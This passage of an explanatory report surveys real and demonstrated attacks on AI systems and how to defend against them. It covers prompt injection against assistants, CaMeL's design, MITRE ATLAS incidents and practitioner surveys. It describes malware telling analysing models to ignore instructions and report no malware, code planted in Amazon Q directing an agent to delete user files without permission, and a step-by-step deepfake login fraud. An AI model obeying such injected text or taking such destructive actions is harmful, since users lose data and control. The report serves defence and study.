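The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI incidents, says that data was stolen before OpenAI fixed the flaw. An AI wrote the entry's summary, and Radware's own account mentions only demonstrations. The summary may be wrongly describing these demonstrations as real thefts, so it is poor evidence that there were any victims.

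Anthropic fixed the GitHub flaw in six days by blocking the file-reading tool from some sensitive system files. The fix stops the attack Microsoft reported, but is narrower than moving the tool into the sandbox, where Microsoft says the key would not have been available.

Microsoft began its investigation after seeing real injection attempts in public projects that used AI tools from several vendors. In one, somebody asked an AI tool to add "diagnostic telemetry" to a documentation page. The tool inserted code that could have stolen visitors' login tokens and proposed the change to the project. The target was a copy of a well-known project, and Microsoft believes the person was testing what would work. The attempt is evidence that outsiders were interested in this kind of attack, but not that anyone had found the flaw in Anthropic's product.

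Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security products. Radware's article advertises its protection for AI agents, Aim Labs belongs to a security company, one of the Gemini researchers works for another, and Microsoft sells security software. The AI vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. The researchers' claims about being first, success rates and the size of the danger deserve more suspicion, because worried readers may become customers.

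### Defences by design

Most of these fixes close one route that an attacker used. A more general approach is to assume that injected text will sometimes fool the model, and to limit what can happen when it does.

Microsoft recommends a simple version called the Agents Rule of Two. An AI workflow should never have all three of these abilities at once:

- reading untrusted text
- access to secrets or sensitive systems
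- changing things or communicating with the outside world

This rule resembles Willison's warning but covers harmful actions as well as stolen data. A workflow that only labels bug reports can easily do without secret keys. The rule is much harder to apply to a personal assistant, which is useful largely because it can read strangers' messages, look up the user's private data and act on both. The rule also doesn't prevent deception. In one of the Gemini demonstrations, an invitation made the assistant recommend an investment to the user, which required neither private data nor any action outside the chat.

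CaMeL is a more ambitious design, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. An assistant built this way can have all three abilities, but untrusted text can't decide which actions it takes. Suppose a user asks it to e-mail the agenda for Thursday's meeting to the organiser:

1. A planning model, which sees only the user's request, writes a short program: find the meeting, get the organiser's address, find the agenda and send it.
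2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program.
3. If a step requires someone to make sense of outside text, such as finding the address in an invitation, the interpreter passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return an answer.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it. Before each action, it checks this information against a security policy. If the policy doesn't allow the action, the interpreter blocks it or asks the user.

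If the invitation also contains an instruction to open the windows, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the planning model never sees the invitation. An attacker might still trick the second model into returning the wrong e-mail address. The policy is meant to catch this, for example by letting the agenda go only to people who already have access to it.

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add actions to the program and that data can go only where the policy allows. The guarantee depends on a correctly working interpreter and a suitable policy, but not on either model recognising an attack. Unlike the proofs for certified image classifiers, it needs no limit on what the attacker writes, because CaMeL restricts the system around the model rather than the model's answers.

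Debenedetti and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, a fairly small drop from the 84% that an undefended system completed. With the filter PIGuard, Gemini failed almost half of the tasks it could otherwise complete, although that experiment used a different set-up, so the results aren't directly comparable.

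AgentDojo may understate the drawbacks, because some requests can't be planned in advance. If a user says "do whatever my accountant asks in her latest e-mail", the right actions depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to read. Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. Strict policies will produce many requests for confirmation, which users may start approving without reading.

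The guarantee also leaves some attacks possible. The second model can still return a false summary of a document, which may mislead the user even though no forbidden action takes place. Private data can also leak indirectly. If a program makes one web request for each unpaid bill, anyone who can count the requests learns how many bills there are. ZombieAgent similarly leaked data through which addresses ChatGPT chose, rather than through anything it wrote in them. CaMeL also depends on its own software being trustworthy, so it would not help against malicious code in the assistant itself, such as the code an attacker added to Amazon's Q extension.

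CaMeL would have stopped the Gemini attack on the home's windows, because answering a question about the calendar doesn't require the home agent. It is less clear whether CaMeL would have stopped EchoLeak, because the attacker needed only an image in Copilot's answer and no extra tool. To block that attack, CaMeL's policy would have had to treat loading an image as an action that can send data out.

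Little evidence yet shows how such designs perform against determined attackers, but vendors have adopted parts of the approach. Google asks for confirmation before risky actions, OpenAI restricts which links ChatGPT may open, and Microsoft points developers to GitHub's design for AI workflows, which isolates untrusted text from the environment where actions run. None of the fixes described for these four products by June 2026 included CaMeL's central feature, a planning model that never reads outside text.

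## Records of real attackers and surveys of practitioners

Almost all the attackers described so far were researchers, and records of other attackers are much scarcer. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue is again the most useful source, because it describes both how each attack worked and the damage it did.

### The 18 incidents in ATLAS

The July 2026 release of ATLAS contains 68 case studies. MITRE labels 50 of them exercises and the other 18 incidents, meaning events outside research. The incidents fall roughly into six groups:

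| What the attackers did | Number | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to fool a model with fake or altered input | 5 | Shanghai tax office, ID.me, phishing pages, ProKYC, Skynet |
| Gave a model misleading data to learn from | 2 | Microsoft's chatbot Tay, VirusTotal |
| Got around a model's safety rules | 1 | Storm-2139 |
| Copied a model through its answers | 1 | Campaigns against Claude |
| Attacked the software, accounts or computers around a model | 7 | Amazon Q, PyTorch, ShadowRay, Postmark, Clearview AI, malicious models on Hugging Face, stolen cloud accounts |
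| Used a model as a tool against someone else | 2 | SesameOp, LAMEHUG |

In half of the incidents, the attackers went after the surrounding software or used a model as a tool, so they did not need to fool one. For example, somebody used the name of Postmark, which sends e-mail for companies, to publish a package that let AI agents use the service. The early versions were harmless. Once people were downloading the package more than 1,000 times a week, the attacker released a version that secretly copied every e-mail to its publisher, while the agents themselves worked normally.

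One of the 18 cases that MITRE labels incidents had no malicious attacker. Researchers found that anyone could register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

The count is a poor measure of how common attacks on AI are. A case gets into the catalogue only if somebody notices the attack and publishes an account, and somebody else then writes it up for ATLAS. Security companies reported at least eight of the 18.

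The catalogue's growth doesn't measure the growth of attacks either. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) describes new ways for outsiders to propose case studies and a switch to monthly updates. MITRE has added 35 of the 68 entries since November 2025, but 27 of them concern events from before that month.

Entries also vary widely in scale. One covers a single fraudster who used wigs, while another covers the theft of cloud accounts to run language models, a type of crime that was still going on in April 2025. Some known events have no case study. The $25 million deepfake fraud against Arup appears under a technique but not as a case study. Microsoft saw real injection attempts on public software projects before its exercise on the Claude Code GitHub Action, but ATLAS has an entry only for the exercise.

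### Fake faces and altered logos

The largest theft of money in the catalogue involved the Shanghai tax office, which used face recognition to check who was logging in. Two people got around it in a scheme that began in 2018:

1. They bought personal details and high-resolution face photographs on an online black market.
2. They registered accounts in the tax system under the victims' names.
3. They bought cheap modified phones and installed a virtual camera, an app that passes off a prepared video as the phone's own camera picture.
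4. They used ready-made software to turn the photographs into videos with realistic effects such as blinking.
5. When the tax system wanted to see the user's face, the phone sent it the video.
6. Logged in as their victims, they sent out invoices from a fake company.

According to MITRE, the pair sent the invoices to supposed clients and collected $77 million. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) write in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that the pair invoiced the government instead.

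The recognition model may well have worked as intended, because the face in each video belonged to the person named on the account. The system failed because its design relied on the phone to send a live picture. A model trained to resist adversarial examples would have accepted the same video. Raff and colleagues would have made people register in person and given them a cryptographic key to prove their identity.

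By 2024, a criminal group was selling a similar method as a product called ProKYC, which produces fake identity documents and deepfake selfie videos for opening accounts at places like cryptocurrency exchanges. MITRE labels ProKYC an incident, but describes how a buyer could use the tool rather than a particular fraud.

One man defrauded California's unemployment office with much simpler equipment. The state relied on ID.me, a company that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Between October 2020 and December 2021, the man obtained fake driving licences that combined other people's details with photographs of himself in wigs, then wore the matching wig for each selfie. The face comparison correctly matched the two pictures, since both showed the same man, but ID.me failed to notice that the licences were fake. He filed at least 180 false claims and received at least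 $3.4 million from the dozens that the state approved. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

The phishing case is the closest of the 18 to the adversarial examples that researchers study. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examines fake login pages that had confused a security company's detector. The detector combines several image classifiers, each checking for a different sign of phishing, such as a close resemblance to a known brand. According to MITRE, the attackers had altered the brand logos by hand, which was enough to beat the classifier that checks for resemblance. The other parts of the detector still caught the pages. The paper's website provides screenshots of 100 pages from the case, so other researchers can judge the changes.

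MITRE writes that the company's logs contained adversarial examples, but Apruzzese and colleagues present the same case as showing a "lack of evidence of adversarial examples". Apruzzese and colleagues seem to use the term only for computed changes, while MITRE also uses it for changes made by hand. Under the broader definition, MITRE is right if the attackers altered the logos to fool a classifier, but they may only have wanted to avoid simpler software that searches for exact copies of a logo.

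### Skynet and Amazon Q

In June 2025 the security company Check Point reported on a piece of malware called Skynet, which someone had uploaded to VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. The program contained a message that instructed any language model analysing it to ignore its previous instructions and report that it had found no malware. The message didn't work on the models Check Point tested. The malware was also unfinished. It displayed the files it gathered from the victim's computer on the screen instead of sending them to anyone, so it looks more like an experiment than a working criminal tool.

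Skynet is the only one of the 18 incidents in which an attacker hid instructions in material for a model to read. MITRE still grades that kind of prompt injection as demonstrated rather than realized, perhaps because this attempt failed. The July 2026 catalogue contains no case of criminals profiting from a prompt injection.

The Amazon Q incident could have done far more damage. Amazon Q is an AI assistant, and one version of it is an extension for code editors. On 13 July 2025, someone with a GitHub account exploited an access token with overly broad permissions to add code to the extension. The code was meant to start an AI agent that could use all its tools without asking permission, and tell it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered extension on 17 July without noticing the addition. It acknowledged the problem on 23 July and had published a clean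 version by 25 July.

Amazon says that a syntax error stopped the code from running and that no customers were affected. The attacker's mistake protected them, rather than any defence of Amazon's, and the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed the command. The attacker also didn't need to hide an instruction in a web page or an e-mail. The command would have come from the extension itself, so a filter that checks outside text would not have inspected it.

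### Stolen accounts and the copying of Claude

The Storm-2139 case is the only incident in the catalogue that centres on jailbreaking. The group collected access credentials that Microsoft's customers had left exposed online and used them to get into accounts on the Azure OpenAI Service. Some members built tools to bypass the service's safeguards, others adapted and supplied the tools, and users produced banned material with them, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft sued the group.

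MITRE doesn't say how the jailbreaks worked or how often they failed. But only the people who build such a tool need to know how to attack a model, so a defence that stops 99 amateurs out of 100 is of limited use if the remaining one can supply the tool to the others.

Stolen accounts also make fees and bans weaker defences against query attacks, because the victim pays the bill and loses the account. The security company Sysdig, which investigated a separate series of such thefts, estimated that unauthorised use of a single Claude 2 model could cost a victim up to $46,000 a day.

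In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. Anthropic said the companies sent about 16 million queries through about 24,000 accounts to copy abilities such as writing code and using software tools. That averages more than five million queries per company, slightly more than the 4.5 million sentences Wallace and colleagues sent to each translation service in 2020.

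The campaign averaged only about 670 queries per account, which could easily pass for ordinary use. An operator can't learn much about such a campaign by looking at one customer at a time, and banning one account barely hinders the attacker. Chen, Carlini and Wagner's proposal to measure a defence by how many accounts an attack uses up makes sense here, but an attacker with 24,000 accounts can lose quite a few and carry on.

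These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the three companies it describes. MITRE's entry cites only Anthropic's report and includes no reply from those companies. Anyone checking the numbers would need Anthropic's logs, and even then might not be able to tell how much the copying improved the other companies' models.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues wrote their paper because thousands of studies had shown how to attack models with sophisticated calculations, while the few recorded attacks mostly relied on guesswork. They argue that real attackers use simple tactics and that companies have therefore given low priority to defences against adversarial examples.

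Their most convincing argument is economic. In a public discussion they quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out that computing an adversarial example is the part of an attack that costs little. A criminal business would have to spend more on engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without a recognisable pattern. He also asked why a company should worry about these attacks first when so many others already get past its detectors.

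Attackers often can't see enough of the target to carry out the calculations either. Facebook's spam protection, for example, is far more complicated than a single classifier that accepts or rejects each post. An ordinary user of such a system may not find out whether, when or why it reacted, and any reaction may come after a long delay or depend on other systems. This makes the query attacks used in laboratory experiments much harder to carry out, because they need a clear answer to each input.

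Research has mostly studied other situations. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on machine learning attacks or defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks, 63% focused on images and 80% used standard benchmark data.

They also cite surveys of practitioners, which support the argument less well. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants didn't know how to respond to attacks on machine learning. When researchers asked practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, the general attitude was "Why do so?" These answers show that companies weren't preparing for such attacks, which could mean that the attacks were rare or that the companies didn't know enough to look for them.

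The records have a similar weakness, because the phishing logs can include only pages that somebody eventually recognised as phishing. If an attacker computed a change that fooled every classifier and nobody complained about the page, it would not be among the 100 screenshots. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that powerful attackers may turn to these models in future. Raff and colleagues expect that attacks on the models will eventually become the easiest option if companies improve only their ordinary security.

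Taken literally, the claim has held up, since MITRE's descriptions of the seven incidents from 2025 and 2026 mention no gradients. The view that attackers use only simple tactics is harder to defend. Running 24,000 accounts to copy a model takes organisation, money and an understanding of how to train one model on another's answers.

The claim is also less reassuring for language models than for image classifiers. A person can't easily find an invisible change to a photograph by trial and error, so attackers who don't compute gradients miss some of the strongest attacks on image classifiers. But Nasr and colleagues found that people writing text by hand could break language model defences that automated attacks had failed to break. If engineering is the main expense, as Berlin says, models that write software may also make computed attacks cheaper.

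### What outsiders can reach

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI, mostly in Europe and North America, between April and July 2023. They asked who could use the respondents' models and how, to find out how many systems an outsider could attack.

Of the participants, 75.5% said that outsiders had no access to the model, and 7.7% said that it was public. In a white-box attack, outsiders need both access to the model and the ability to submit inputs, and only 4.1% of the participants' systems allowed both. The figure rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required.

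The table shows how many queries outsiders could send. The last column shows how many queries black-box attacks needed in 11 research papers.

| Queries | Participants who allowed this many | Papers whose attack needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
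| No answer | 19.1% | – |

Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume attackers can make too many queries, because most attacks need between 100 and 1,000 and hardly any companies set their limit in that range. This somewhat overstates the mismatch, because a system with no limit also allows an attack that needs 500 queries. About 24% of participants allowed at least 1,000 queries, which is enough for all eight attacks in that range.

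The figures for white-box attacks may be too low for a different reason. Participants could report only the access they knew about, and the owners of the open container registries presumably didn't know that strangers could download their models. In addition, 48.1% of participants had adapted someone else's model. If the original model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a surrogate.

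Participants' knowledge of AI security had no measurable connection with how much access outsiders had. The companies that kept outsiders away may have done so for business reasons, such as using the model only internally, and could remove that protection without realising it when they turn the model into a product.

The survey provides little evidence about chatbots because Grosse and colleagues didn't send it to people who said they worked only with something like ChatGPT. They also finished it before AI assistants commonly had access to e-mail and files.

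### When a robust model is worth its cost

Raff and colleagues looked at the problem from a company's side and calculated when a robust model is worth its extra training cost and its loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of inputs that are attacks and z the accuracy that the company gives up for robustness. Suppose that every attack fools the ordinary model, the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on other inputs, and all mistakes cost the same. Leaving training costs aside, the two models are then equally good when

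z = A · p

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the company can give up at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy, so the robust model must be at least 94.05% accurate.

This calculation favours robust models. The 71.07% network from the CIFAR-10 leaderboard still gets about 29% of images wrong under attack. At that failure rate, the company would benefit from a robust model only if it lost less than about 0.7 points of accuracy, and the best robust networks lose a point or two.

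But an attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. A bank that lends to the wrong person by accident can often get the money back, whereas a fraudster may already have moved it abroad. If an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake and robustness lowers accuracy by one point, the robust model is worth using once about one input in 7,000 is an attack, even with the 29% failure rate. The result depends almost entirely on how common and how expensive attacks are, and few companies can know either number in advance.

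Raff and colleagues estimated how likely different attacks are for an average company, using their own judgement rather than data. They considered it realistic that a black-box attack could fool a model, but called white-box attacks impractical because someone with that much access usually has an easier way to cause harm. They also reviewed eight well-known cases, most of them from ATLAS. The attackers were researchers in six of these, and the only clear crime was the Shanghai tax fraud.

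The other ratings fit the records less well. Raff and colleagues rate poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, as unrealistic. But around 2020, somebody uploaded many altered copies of a ransomware file to VirusTotal, and several security companies began to classify the copies as that ransomware, although most of the copies wouldn't run. The review left out cases without a further detailed source, and ATLAS lists no such source for this case.

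They also call model theft unrealistic, arguing that building a model would be easier and that a thief would always be behind the original. They point out that to copy a translation service with more than 100 languages, a thief would have to repeat the attack over 5,000 times, once for each pair. This argument makes sense for most companies, but it is weaker for the developers of leading language models, where one set of queries can cover many abilities and a competitor may be happy to be slightly behind if it saves enough money. If Anthropic's figures are right, three companies made that choice.

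### Attacks that nobody reports

Victims can take a long time to notice an attack. The man with the wigs filed claims for more than a year. Attackers had been taking over computers that ran Ray for at least seven months before researchers discovered the attacks, and the intruders behind SesameOp spent several months inside their victim's network. All of these left traces, such as payments, heavy computer use or malicious files, but an image that a classifier mislabels may leave nothing that anyone would investigate.

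Grosse and colleagues asked practitioners to rate how detectable attacks on their systems would be, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers averaged 50 and varied widely, and the researchers concluded that they were too uninformative to use. Many participants probably did not know the answer.

A company that notices an attack may prefer to keep quiet. Security companies have an incentive to publicise attacks, because they can get attention even for one that harmed nobody. Skynet and the altered Amazon Q extension both have entries in ATLAS, although neither is known to have done any damage. The public record therefore probably leaves out many successful attacks and includes some failed ones.

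Nobody can reliably estimate the total number of attacks from these records. If victims noticed half of all attacks, recognised the role of AI in half of those and reported a tenth of the ones they recognised, each known incident would represent 40 attacks. If all three shares were a tenth, it would represent 1,000.

Very high estimates are still hard to believe. In 2020 the research firm Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Companies fail to notice or report many attacks, but they could hardly have overlooked a kind that made up nearly a third of all cyberattacks.
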